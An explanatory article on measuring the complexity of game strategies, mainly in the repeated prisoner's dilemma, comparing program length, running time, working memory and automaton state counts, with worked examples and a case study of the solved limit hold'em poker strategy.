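# The complexity of strategies: description length, running time and memory

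## What does it take to specify a strategy in a repeated game?

The complexity of a strategy is a measure of what a player needs to carry it out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, traditionally lets a player adopt any strategy, however long or laborious. Criticism of this assumption as unrealistic goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Economists later tried to address the problem with models of computation, an effort that Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, traces to papers from 1985 and 1986 by Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein. Since then researchers have measured strategies by the length of the shortest program that carries them out, by the computing steps needed to choose a move, and by the memory a player needs during play. A strategy can be very simple by one measure and extremely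 complex by another. Most of this work concerns repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times, because repeating even a very small game creates an enormous number of possible strategies.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without first seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

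| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors score only 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each.

In the repeated version, the players make this choice T times and see each other's move after every round. A *history* is the list of both players' moves so far, which is empty before round 1. A *strategy* is a rule that gives a move for every possible history, including histories that never come up in play. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move.

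Suppose tit-for-tat meets an opponent who plays C, D, D, C. Tit-for-tat plays C, C, D, D, and its payoffs are 3, 0, 1 and 5, for a total of 9 and an average of 2.25 per round. The discounted payoff gives later rounds less weight by multiplying the payoff of round t by δ^(t−1), where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the discounted payoff here is 3 + 0 + 0.81 + 3.645, or about 7.46. Over a fixed number of rounds, total and average payoff rank strategies in the same order. If the game never ends, totals usually grow without bound, so theorists use the long-run average or the discounted sum.

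### Why unlimited players defect throughout

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. If payoffs are added up over 100 rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. That earns 3 × 99 + 5 = 302. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Two tit-for-tat players earn 300 each, but either could earn 302 by switching, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

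Backward induction takes this much further. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect whatever the history. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they know that their moves in that round won't be rewarded or punished later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to round 1. Both players defect in all 100 rounds and end up with 100 each, instead of the 300 each they would get by always cooperating.

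Backward induction assumes that the players would choose well after every history, even an unexpected one. Nash equilibrium requires less but leads to the same play. If two strategies without random moves produce any cooperation, there is a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. This gains at least 1 in that round (1 instead of 0, or 5 instead of 3) and still yields at least 1 in each later round, which is what mutual defection yielded. So the pair is not an equilibrium. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* contrasts this result with experiments, in which real players do achieve some cooperation.

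The proof depends on both players knowing which round is last. Without a known last round, players can sustain cooperation. Suppose the game continues forever with discount factor δ, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and always defects after it. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−δ), and defecting from the first round on is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ), so cooperating does at least as well whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

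The breakdown of cooperation also requires a player who can make the profitable switch. "Always defect" is about as simple as a strategy can be, so the equilibrium itself is easy to play. The deviation that destroys cooperation is harder, because to defect in round 100 and not before, a player has to know that it is round 100. Theories of limited players build on this difficulty. Neyman argues that bounds on complexity, possibly very large ones, can justify cooperation in the finite game while every player still strictly maximizes payoff.

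### Counting the strategies

Ordinary equilibrium analysis assumes that players can carry out any strategy they choose. Neyman and Okada (2009) point out in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* that this assumption seems harmless when a player has only a few strategies, but much less so when the game is repeated.

Take three rounds. A full history lists both players' moves, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible histories at which a player may have to act, and 2^21, or about two million, ways to assign moves to them. Much of that is duplication. A strategy that opens with C will never meet a history in which its own first move was D, so what it prescribes there makes no difference to any play of the game. Game theorists therefore lump together strategies that no opponent could ever tell apart. What remains is a rule that reacts to the opponent's moves alone,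 since the player can reconstruct its own past moves from the rule. For three rounds such a rule is a row of seven entries:

| Opponent's moves so far | none | C | D | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| An arbitrary strategy | D | D | C | C | D | D | C |

Any way of filling in the row is a strategy, so there are 2^7 = 128 of them.

Before round t, the opponent can have played 2^(t−1) different sequences of moves. A strategy needs an entry, C or D, for each sequence, which makes 2^T − 1 entries over T rounds. There are therefore 2^(2^T − 1) strategies, the figure that Halpern gives. This number grows double-exponentially in T. It is about two billion for five rounds and has 308 digits for ten. For T = 100 it has about 4 × 10^29 digits, which Neyman remarks is more than the number of letters in all the world's books.

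The same counting applies to games other than the prisoner's dilemma. If a player has a moves and the opponents' moves can combine in b ways each round (with b at least 2), Neyman and Okada's formula gives a^((b^T − 1)/(b − 1)) strategies over T rounds. For three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, that is 3^13, or about 1.6 million.

A counting argument shows that most strategies need long descriptions because there are so many strategies. In any language that describes strategies with strings of 0s and 1s, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1 strings shorter than L bits, and each describes at most one strategy. When L = 2^T − 2, there are 2^(2^T − 2) − 1 such strings, one fewer than half the number of strategies. So more than half of all strategies have no description shorter than 2^T − 2 bits.

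For T = 10 the bound is 1,022 bits, and the bare table, with one bit for each entry, takes 1,023. So for most strategies even the shortest description saves at most one bit over the table, and fewer than one strategy in a thousand can save more than ten. A strategy's *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that carries it out. Changing the programming language changes the description length of particular strategies, but the bound holds in every language because it comes from counting strings. In an infinitely repeated game, most strategies have no program at all, because there are only countably many finite programs and uncountably many strategies.

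The counting argument implies that most strategies allowed by the standard definition are too long for anyone to write down, even for a game of moderate length. It is not a claim about the particular strategies that players want to use. Tit-for-tat and "always defect" can each be described in one line, and Halpern observes that people "typically rely on simple heuristics" of this sort rather than on extensive computation.

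### Machines that play

Measuring a strategy's running time or memory use requires a model of how the player computes its moves. The most general model in common use is the *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite program and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, and the program determines what to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and which instruction comes next. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) models a strategy as a Turing machine, possibly with access to random bits, that outputs a move in each round based on its internal memory and the history so far.

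A *finite automaton* is far more restricted, since it has no tape. Neyman's definition has four parts: a finite set of states, a start state, a function that gives the move to make in each state, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the opponents' latest moves. The current state is all that carries over from one round to the next. The size of the automaton is its number of states. Tit-for-tat needs two, with "friendly" as the start state:

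| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | C | Friendly | Hostile |
| Hostile | D | Friendly | Hostile |

Against the opponent from earlier, who plays C, D, D, C, the automaton starts in the friendly state and stays there after round 1. It moves to the hostile state after round 2, stays there after round 3, and returns to the friendly state after round 4. The history grows by two moves every round, but the automaton has only two states, and an automaton for "always defect" needs only one.

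Turing machines also make it possible to sort problems by difficulty, according to how the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the size of the input. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. At n = 100, the first is 10,000 steps and the second about 10^30. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be much faster than one taking n^10000, but defends the distinction because it has matched practical experience so often.

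*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if those solutions are hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of problems, called *NP-complete*, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all.

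*PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. It includes perfect play in Hex or Reversi on boards of growing size. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Aaronson explains that memory should be a more powerful resource than time because a computer can reuse a memory cell but not a moment of time.

Most specialists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and Fortnow, writing in December 2026, does not expect to see P and NP separated in his lifetime. How much time the hard problems need is also in dispute. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, holds that certain NP-complete problems need fully exponential time. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the AI company OpenAI has published a claimed disproof and has asked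 experts, including the hypothesis's proposers, to examine it. Even a correct disproof would leave P versus NP open, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

All these classes assume inputs that grow in size. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* notes that "polynomial in the size of the game" has no meaning for one fixed game, so the paper uses a sequence of ever larger games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stage game stays small and the history is the input that grows.

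### What a player can run short of

A player may face limits on the length of its program, the time it has to compute each move, or the memory it has to keep track of the game. Early work focused on program length. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) notes that the first studies with Turing machines as players measured the machine's size but not its running time.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* limits the number of steps a player can take, and every comparison takes at least one tick of the clock. The paper also has to limit either memory or preparation time before the game. Otherwise a player could write down a strategy in advance for every possible number of rounds, then go straight to the right one on learning how long the game will last.

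*Working memory* is the bits that a player keeps and rewrites during play, not counting the fixed program. Neyman and Okada mention two ways to limit it, by bounding a Turing machine's tape or by bounding how many past rounds a player can recall.

Tit-for-tat needs only a one-line program, about one step per move, and one bit of memory. A strategy picked at random for a 100-round game almost certainly needs a table of about 10^30 bits to describe it. But if that table is laid out as a branching tree, the player only has to follow one branch per round and remember at most 99 of the opponent's moves.

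## How can a strategy be short to write down but costly to carry out?

A strategy's description length is the size of its shortest program, however long that program takes to choose each move and however much memory it uses. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) therefore consider the classical theory of description length inadequate on its own for studying efficient computation.

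### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the theory of description length in the 1960s. In its basic form, it deals with strings of 0s and 1s. The description length of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the only part of the program that grows with the row is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first n binary digits of π look random, but a fixed program can print them given n, so their description length also grows only like log n. By contrast, a record of n coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than n bits, because the counting argument for strategies also applies to strings.

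The row of 2^T − 1 entries that defines a strategy for T rounds is a string of Cs and Ds, equivalent to a string of 0s and 1s. A program that prints this row needs only a fixed extra instruction to play the game by printing the whole row and looking up the entry for the current history. Conversely, a program that plays the game can print the row by working through the opponent's possible sequences in order, if it is also given T, which takes about log2 T bits. So the row and the strategy have nearly the same description length, but their running times can be very different. In a 100-round game, a player who reprints the row before every move writes out about 10^30 entries each time.

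Economists have nevertheless used this measure to define the cost of carrying out a strategy. Smith (2000), in *On Kolmogorov Complexity and the Costs of Carrying out Strategies*, proposes such a definition for finitely repeated games. It includes many other complexity measures as special cases.

The choice of programming language has a limited effect on description length. Suppose the shortest Java program for a strategy has 5,000 bits. Someone who only has LISP can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP, and put the 5,000 bits after it. The LISP description is then longer by the size of the translator, which is the same for every strategy. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that description length is well defined only up to an additive constant, and that the exact K of one particular object is not very meaningful. This is a limitation for game theory, where many of the interesting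 strategies are tiny. A translator can be far longer than any sensible program for tit-for-tat, so "one line" is about as precise a measure of its length as is useful. The theory is more informative about how description length grows when a number in the strategy grows.

No program can compute the description length of every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, measure each one, and print the first with a description length above two million bits. But this program would have only a little over a million bits, so the string it printed would have a description shorter than two million bits, which is a contradiction. A computer can approach the description length K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. It can't tell when to stop, because a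 shorter program that is still running might yet print x. So anyone can show that a strategy is simple by writing a short program for it, but there is no general way to show that a particular strategy is complex.

### Five strategies

The strategies in this table are easy to state, but each needs a different combination of time and memory. Time means the work a player does to choose one move, assuming the player keeps notes from round to round.

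| Strategy | Program length | Time per move | Working memory | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | One line | About one step | 1 bit | 2 |
| Cooperate for a million rounds, then defect | One line plus about 20 bits | At most about 20 steps | 20 bits | 1,000,001 |
| Defect if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated | One line | At most about log2 t steps in round t | About log2 t bits in round t | No finite number is enough |
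| Search a game tree with b moves at each turn, d turns deep | A short program plus the rules of the game | About b^d steps | Proportional to d | Up to about b^(d/2) |
| Repeat a random cycle of n moves | About n bits | About one step | log2 n bits | n |

The program for "cooperate for a million rounds, then defect" contains the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is 1,048,576. During play it also needs a 20-bit counter. A finite automaton has no counter, so it needs a separate state for every value. No two points in the cooperative phase can share a state, because they have different numbers of cooperative moves left. After 10 rounds, for example, there are 999,990 left, and after 11 there are 999,989. The automaton therefore needs a million states in which it cooperates and one in which it defects.

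A random cycle of a million moves also needs a million states, and the player tracks its place in the cycle with a 20-bit pointer. By those two measures, it is no harder than counting to a million. But for almost all such cycles, the shortest program is about as long as the cycle itself, which is a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes.

*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) gives an example of a simple rule that no finite automaton can follow: "Defect if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated." Suppose an automaton has m states and the opponent opens with anywhere from 0 to m cooperative moves. There are m + 1 possible openings, so two of them, of lengths i < j, must leave the automaton in the same state. If the opponent then defects i + 1 times, the rule requires defection after the shorter opening, because defections are in the majority,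 but cooperation after the longer one. The automaton makes the same move in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

A player can avoid this problem by keeping a counter of defections minus cooperative moves, which needs no more than 21 bits even after a million rounds. The time in the table applies only to a player who keeps this counter. A player who keeps no notes and rereads the whole history before each move reads t − 1 of the opponent's moves in round t, or about 500 billion in total over a million rounds.

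Full search applies to games such as Reversi, in which the players take turns and see the whole board. The program tries each of its own moves, each reply to it, each reply to that, and so on for d turns. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. It keeps in memory only the line of play it is examining and the best score so far at each level. With 30 moves at each turn and d = 10, there are about 6 × 10^14 positions, and a computer that examines a billion positions per second needs about a week. Searching one turn deeper multiplies the time by 30 but adds only one level to the memory.

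The search program's running time is b^d, but a different program may choose equally good moves much faster. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Full search takes exponential time here too, but a player can find a winning move almost at once with a short rule, which is to add the heap sizes in binary without carrying. To show that a strategy takes a long time to carry out, one has to rule out every fast program for it, or at least every fast program of reasonable length.

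### Converting one measure into another

Some of these quantities put limits on others. An automaton facing an opponent with two actions needs one bit per state for its own move, and two entries per state to say which state comes next. With m states, each entry takes log2 m bits, so the whole table takes

m + 2m log2 m bits.

For m = 1,024 this comes to 1,024 + 20,480 = 21,504 bits. To run the automaton, a player only has to remember the current state, which takes 10 bits. The formula gives an upper limit on description length, and an automaton with a regular structure can have a much shorter description. The automaton that counts to a million would need a table of about 41 million bits, but a line of code and a 20-bit number describe it completely.

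A player who carries s bits of memory from one round to the next can be in at most 2^s different conditions, so an automaton with 2^s states can play the same strategy. Conversely, if the smallest automaton for a strategy has m states, the player needs at least log2 m bits of memory to tell them apart.

This only holds if the player can't look up the history. Chen and colleagues found that a memory limit does little to constrain a player who can reread all past moves, because the player can encode intermediate results in its own moves and read them back later. In their model, the player sees only the opponent's last move and its own N stored bits, and outputs a new move and N new bits. They compare this to the usual design of a game-playing program, which updates a record after each move instead of rereading the whole history. They also add the size of the program to the memory it uses. By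 that measure, the random cycle of a million moves needs more than a million bits, although its working memory is only 20 bits.

Memory also limits time. At any moment, the situation of a machine confined to s bits of tape consists of the contents of the tape (2^s possibilities), the position of the head (s possibilities) and the current instruction (Q possibilities). If the same situation recurs, the machine will loop forever. A machine that halts must therefore do so within Q × s × 2^s steps, and Chen and colleagues use this number as a cut-off for machines that might otherwise run on. The limit is roughly 2^s, since the other factors are comparatively small. A machine visits one cell per step, so it can touch at most t cells in t steps, which means a fast program can't use much working memory. A program that uses little memory can still be very slow, as full search is.

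No computable function of a program's length limits how long the program can run before halting. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every L-bit program that halts does so within f(L) steps. Then anyone could find out whether a program halts by running it for f(L) steps and checking whether it had finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for all programs, so f doesn't exist. The longest running time among L-bit programs that halt, known as the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any computable function of L.

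Even the shortest program for a string can take extremely long to run. Antunes, Souto and colleagues (*On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, 2013) construct an infinite sequence of strings, each one bit longer than the last, whose shortest programs have running times that grow faster than every computable function. Yet a program that contains such a string and copies it out needs little more time than it takes to write the string. A player who cycles through the string could therefore play quickly from a stored copy or very slowly by reconstructing it from its shortest description, but a limit on program length alone might allow only the slow method.

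It may be impossible to tell whether a program is a strategy at all, because a program that never halts on some history never makes a move there. Chen and colleagues point out that no general method can detect this, so they set a time limit and count the move as a defection if the program exceeds it.

### Measures that combine length and time

The definition of description length can include a clock of this kind. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a function fixed in advance, such as the cube of the length of x (Lu and Oliveira, 2022, *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*). For a strategy, it is natural to apply the clock to each move.

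A player with 10^18 steps per move can run the short program for the ten-turn search. A player with only 1,000 steps can't, and without some shortcut like the one in Nim has to work from a stored table. The table needs entries only for positions that can come up when the player follows the strategy, so it branches only on the opponent's moves. If the opponent moves first, the table has 30 + 30² + … + 30^5 entries, or about 25 million. At 5 bits per entry, it takes about 126 million bits, or 16 megabytes. The lower step limit may therefore raise the description length from a page of code to 16 megabytes, even though the moves are the same.

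Description length with a time limit of t steps, K^t, is computable in principle, because a computer can run every shorter program for t steps and see what it prints. Goldberg and colleagues describe the standard version of the problem as deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. Checking a proposed program is easy, since one can run it, but finding one may mean trying exponentially many. Lu and Oliveira report a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that ties this difficulty to cryptography. *One-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist if and only if K^t is hard to estimate for typical random strings. So if secure cryptography is possible, there is no efficient general way to tell whether a large table of moves can be produced by a short and reasonably fast program.

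The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure without a fixed clock, in which a slow program pays for its time. Levin's *Kt complexity* is the smallest value of

program length + log2(running time),

over all programs that print x. Under this formula, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives simple limits for a string of n bits. Kt is at least log2 n, because writing out the string takes n steps, and at most about n + log2 n, because a program can always contain the whole string. A random cycle of a million moves is close to the upper limit, at about 1,000,020 bits. A million cooperative moves in a row cost about 40 bits plus a constant, 20 for the number and 20 for the time.

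Lu and Oliveira illustrate Kt complexity with prime numbers. The fastest known method that is certain to produce an n-bit prime without random choices takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Its program is short because it contains only fixed instructions and n. Some 1,000-bit prime therefore has a description length of perhaps a few hundred bits, most of them for the fixed instructions, but the program would run for about 2^500 steps. The prime's Kt complexity is at most 500 bits plus the length of the program, compared with a little over 1,000 bits for writing the prime out.

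The logarithm in Kt comes from the time it takes to search for programs. Running every program of length L for t steps each takes about 2^L × t steps, which equals 2^(L + log2 t). Kt therefore measures how long blind search would take to find an object. Lu and Oliveira make this precise for primes. If some n-bit primes have small Kt complexity, Levin's search will find them in about 2^Kt steps.

Kt is harder to defend as a measure of how hard a strategy is to play. The week-long search adds only about 49 bits, because 30^10 is about 2^49. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, its Kt complexity is about 10,050, while the table that answers immediately scores 126 million. Kt therefore ranks the search as far less complex than the table, but few players who had to move today would agree. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes Levin's formula as one of a continuum of possible measures,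 which can give length and the logarithm of time other weights and can also include memory. The mathematics of programs doesn't determine these weights, so a theorist who wants to model a particular player has to find them elsewhere.

*Logical depth* separates the length of a description from the time needed to carry it out. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced it to capture the idea that some objects show signs of a long history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he observes that a random string has a long description but isn't deep, because a program can contain the string and print it at once. A string of zeros isn't deep either, since a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of π might be deep, because they look random and the obvious short program has to calculate the first million digits and discard them.

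Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the exact definition, which has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. Any program that produces the object quickly is therefore longer than it needs to be. Bennett includes programs slightly longer than the shortest because a definition based on the shortest program alone would be unstable. It could count an object as deep even if a program one bit longer were a billion times faster. The measure can still jump with this allowance. For the strings that Antunes and colleagues construct, allowing one more bit at a certain point reduces the running time by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

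By this standard, tit-for-tat and the random cycle are both shallow. Tit-for-tat's short program is fast, and the random cycle's fast program is about as short as any program for it. Full search of a difficult game is the natural candidate for a deep strategy, because its short program is slow and its fast table is enormous. But nobody can prove that it is deep. Bennett notes that no process can be shown to generate depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses until someone shows that P and PSPACE differ. Full search needs memory only in proportion to d, so a proof that it is exponentially deep would also have to show that P and PSPACE differ. Every such game may have a shortcut like the one in Nim, although that would astonish most specialists.

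### Paying for time in advance

The search program and the table produce the same moves, and a player can turn the program into the table by running the search before the game and storing the answers. A limit on time per move does little to restrict a player whose preparation is unlimited, so *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* has to restrict memory or preparation as well.

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker solved in 2015, shows how demanding this conversion is at full scale. The game has two players, fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, count 3.19 × 10^14 points at which a player may have to decide. Merging equivalent situations, such as hands that differ only in which suit is which, reduces this to 1.38 × 10^13. A strategy has to give probabilities for folding, calling and raising at each of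 these points, because a player who always acted the same way with the same cards would reveal them.

The program plays against itself, going through the entire game tree repeatedly. At each decision point it keeps a running total for every action of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. If a total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. On the next pass it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this procedure moves towards a Nash equilibrium.

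Bowling and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. It made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, which would have taken a single core 900 years. The values would have filled 262 terabytes, but the group compressed them to 10.9 terabytes, a little over six bits for each distinct decision point. A perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of the basic bet per game against the resulting strategy. A person who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably distinguish the strategy from an exact solution.

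The description length of this strategy is tiny compared with the table. Each pass covers the whole tree without random sampling, so anyone with the rules of poker, the update procedure and the number of passes, 1,579, could regenerate the values. A player with only that program would need 900 core-years of computation before playing the first hand. This running time would add little to Levin's measure. At 2.1 billion cycles per second, 900 core-years is about 2^66 cycles, which adds 66 bits to the length of the program, while the stored values take up almost 9 × 10^13 bits.

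The more often the strategy is used, the less preparation time there is per game. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report that visitors to their website had played 3,564,094 games against the program in two years. They also mention that the 900 core-years include work on an alternative version of the strategy that turned out worse and that they discarded. Including that work, the computation averages about 2.2 core-hours per game, and the average falls with every further game. The 10.9 terabytes stay the same however many games the program plays.

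## What does counting the states of an automaton measure?

Gossner, Hernández and Peretz describe automata as a central model of players with limited cognitive abilities. The usual measure of such a player is the number of states in its automaton. Many different automata can carry out the same strategy, some of them with duplicate states, but a theorem from the late 1980s shows that the number of states in the smallest one depends only on the strategy.

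### States and continuations

After any sequence of the opponent's moves, the part of a strategy that covers the rest of the game is itself a strategy, called a *continuation*. Tit-for-tat has two continuations, because only the opponent's last move affects how it plays from then on. If the opponent has just cooperated, or hasn't moved yet, the continuation is "open with C, then copy the opponent". If the opponent has just defected, it is "open with D, then copy the opponent".

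The smallest automaton for a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has distinct continuations. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, credit this theorem to Neyman and to Ehud Kalai and William Stanford, and regard it as the foundation for measuring complexity by automaton size.

An automaton needs at least one state for each distinct continuation of the strategy it plays. If two sequences of the opponent's moves lead to the same state, the automaton will respond in the same way to the same later moves, because the state is its only record of the past.

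That number of states is also enough. The automaton has one state for each distinct continuation and starts in the state for the whole strategy. In each state, it plays the first move of that continuation. After the opponent's reply, it goes to the state for the continuation that remains. The current state and the opponent's reply determine the next state, because identical continuations remain identical after the same further move.

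The number of states therefore measures how many kinds of past a player must tell apart because they call for different future play. No finite automaton can play a strategy with infinitely many continuations, such as "defect if the opponent has defected more often than cooperated".

Neyman counts only continuations that can arise when the player follows the strategy, while Kalai and Stanford also count those that arise after the player's own mistakes. Consider the rule "cooperate, but if you ever defect by accident, defect forever". If the player follows this rule without mistakes, no opponent could distinguish it from "always cooperate", so it has one state in Neyman's count. It has two in Kalai and Stanford's. Their count is appropriate for theories that require good play after every history, including those the player was supposed to avoid.

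### The two-state strategies

The two-state case is small enough to work out by hand. Call the states 1 and 2, and always start in state 1. Each state has a move, C or D, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. Each state also needs a next state for each of the opponent's two moves, which gives 2^4 = 16 possibilities. That makes 64 tables, but many of them describe the same strategy:

| Type of table | Tables | New strategies |
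|---|---|---|
| Both states make the same move | 32 | 2 ("always cooperate" and "always defect") |
| The moves differ, but the automaton never leaves state 1 | 8 | 0 |
| The moves differ, and the automaton can reach state 2 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **64** | **26** |

The 24 strategies in the third row include tit-for-tat and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. Another alternates between C and D whatever the opponent does. Three states give 5,832 tables and 1,054 distinct strategies.

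In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Stephen Wolfram enumerated these small machines and played them against one another. He counted 22 distinct two-state machines and 956 with three states. Treating strategies that differ only in their opening move as one gives exactly these totals, so this is presumably his convention. The 26 strategies include four such pairs: tit-for-tat and a version that opens with D; "always cooperate" and "defect once, then always cooperate"; "always defect" and "cooperate once, then always defect"; and the two rules that play the opposite of the opponent's last move.

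The payoff from a single opening move doesn't affect a long-run average, but the move can change play in every later round. Ordinary tit-for-tat cooperates with grim trigger forever and averages 3 per round. If tit-for-tat opens with D instead, grim trigger responds by defecting forever, and tit-for-tat's long-run average is 1.

Wolfram's main game was *matching pennies*. Two players each choose one of two actions, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point if they don't. The best two-state machine averaged about 0.15 points per round against the other two-state machines. The best three-state machine averaged 0.59 against the 22 two-state machines, and the best four-state machine won every round in the long run against 16 of them. Wolfram also made random changes to a ten-state machine, keeping each one that didn't lower its score. The resulting machine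 eventually won every round against all 22 opponents, settling into different groups of states for different opponents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger came first among the two-state machines and tit-for-tat finished well down the list, but tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's well-known tournament of submitted programs. The mix of opponents probably explains much of the difference. Against the machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its opponent does, grim trigger ends up always defecting and scores 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. Tit-for-tat is always one round behind, so it scores 5 and 0 in turn and averages 2.5. A complete enumeration includes many such unresponsive rules, but few people would submit one to a tournament. Wolfram's rankings show which machines do well against a uniform mixture of all small machines, which isn't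 the same as being in equilibrium.

### What the count leaves out

An automaton looks up its next state, and the state count doesn't measure how hard that state would be to compute. If one state stood for a 600-digit number and the next for its prime factors, moving from the first to the second would still take one step. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls his use of the measure "fairly naive" and suggests that other measures might take the complexity of the transition function into account. Neither he nor Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, counts the computation needed to work out which rule to use. Ben-Porath suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who have to act through limited devices.

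The count also doesn't measure how closely a player has to watch the opponent. The alternating strategy and tit-for-tat both have two states, but only tit-for-tat requires the player to observe the opponent's moves. In 1990 Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proposed a measure based on transitions that distinguishes such strategies by how much monitoring they require.

*Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Hubie Chen, 2010) introduces two more measures, both of which leave permanent punishment out of the count. A *threat state* is one that the automaton never leaves and in which it holds the opponent to the lowest payoff it can enforce. All other states are *normal*. One measure counts normal states, and the other counts transitions between normal states, including those from a state to itself.

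Another approach limits how far back a player can look. A strategy has *bounded recall* of m rounds if each move depends only on the last m rounds, with a fixed imaginary history supplying the missing rounds at the start of the game. The table compares these measures for five simple strategies. The recall column assumes that players remember their own moves as well as their opponent's.

| Strategy | States | Normal states | Normal transitions | Rounds of recall |
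|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Alternate C and D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grim trigger has more states than "always cooperate" but fewer normal transitions, so the two measures rank these strategies in opposite orders. Grim trigger also needs to recall only the last round, because a player who defected in that round knows that the punishment has begun. If players could remember only the opponent's moves, no finite recall would be enough, since the opponent's only defection could have happened arbitrarily long ago.

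An automaton with at most |A|^m states can play any strategy with m rounds of recall, where |A| is the number of combinations of moves the players can make in one round. The automaton uses one state for each possible record of the last m rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma |A| is 4, so a strategy with ten rounds of recall needs at most 4^10 states, about a million.

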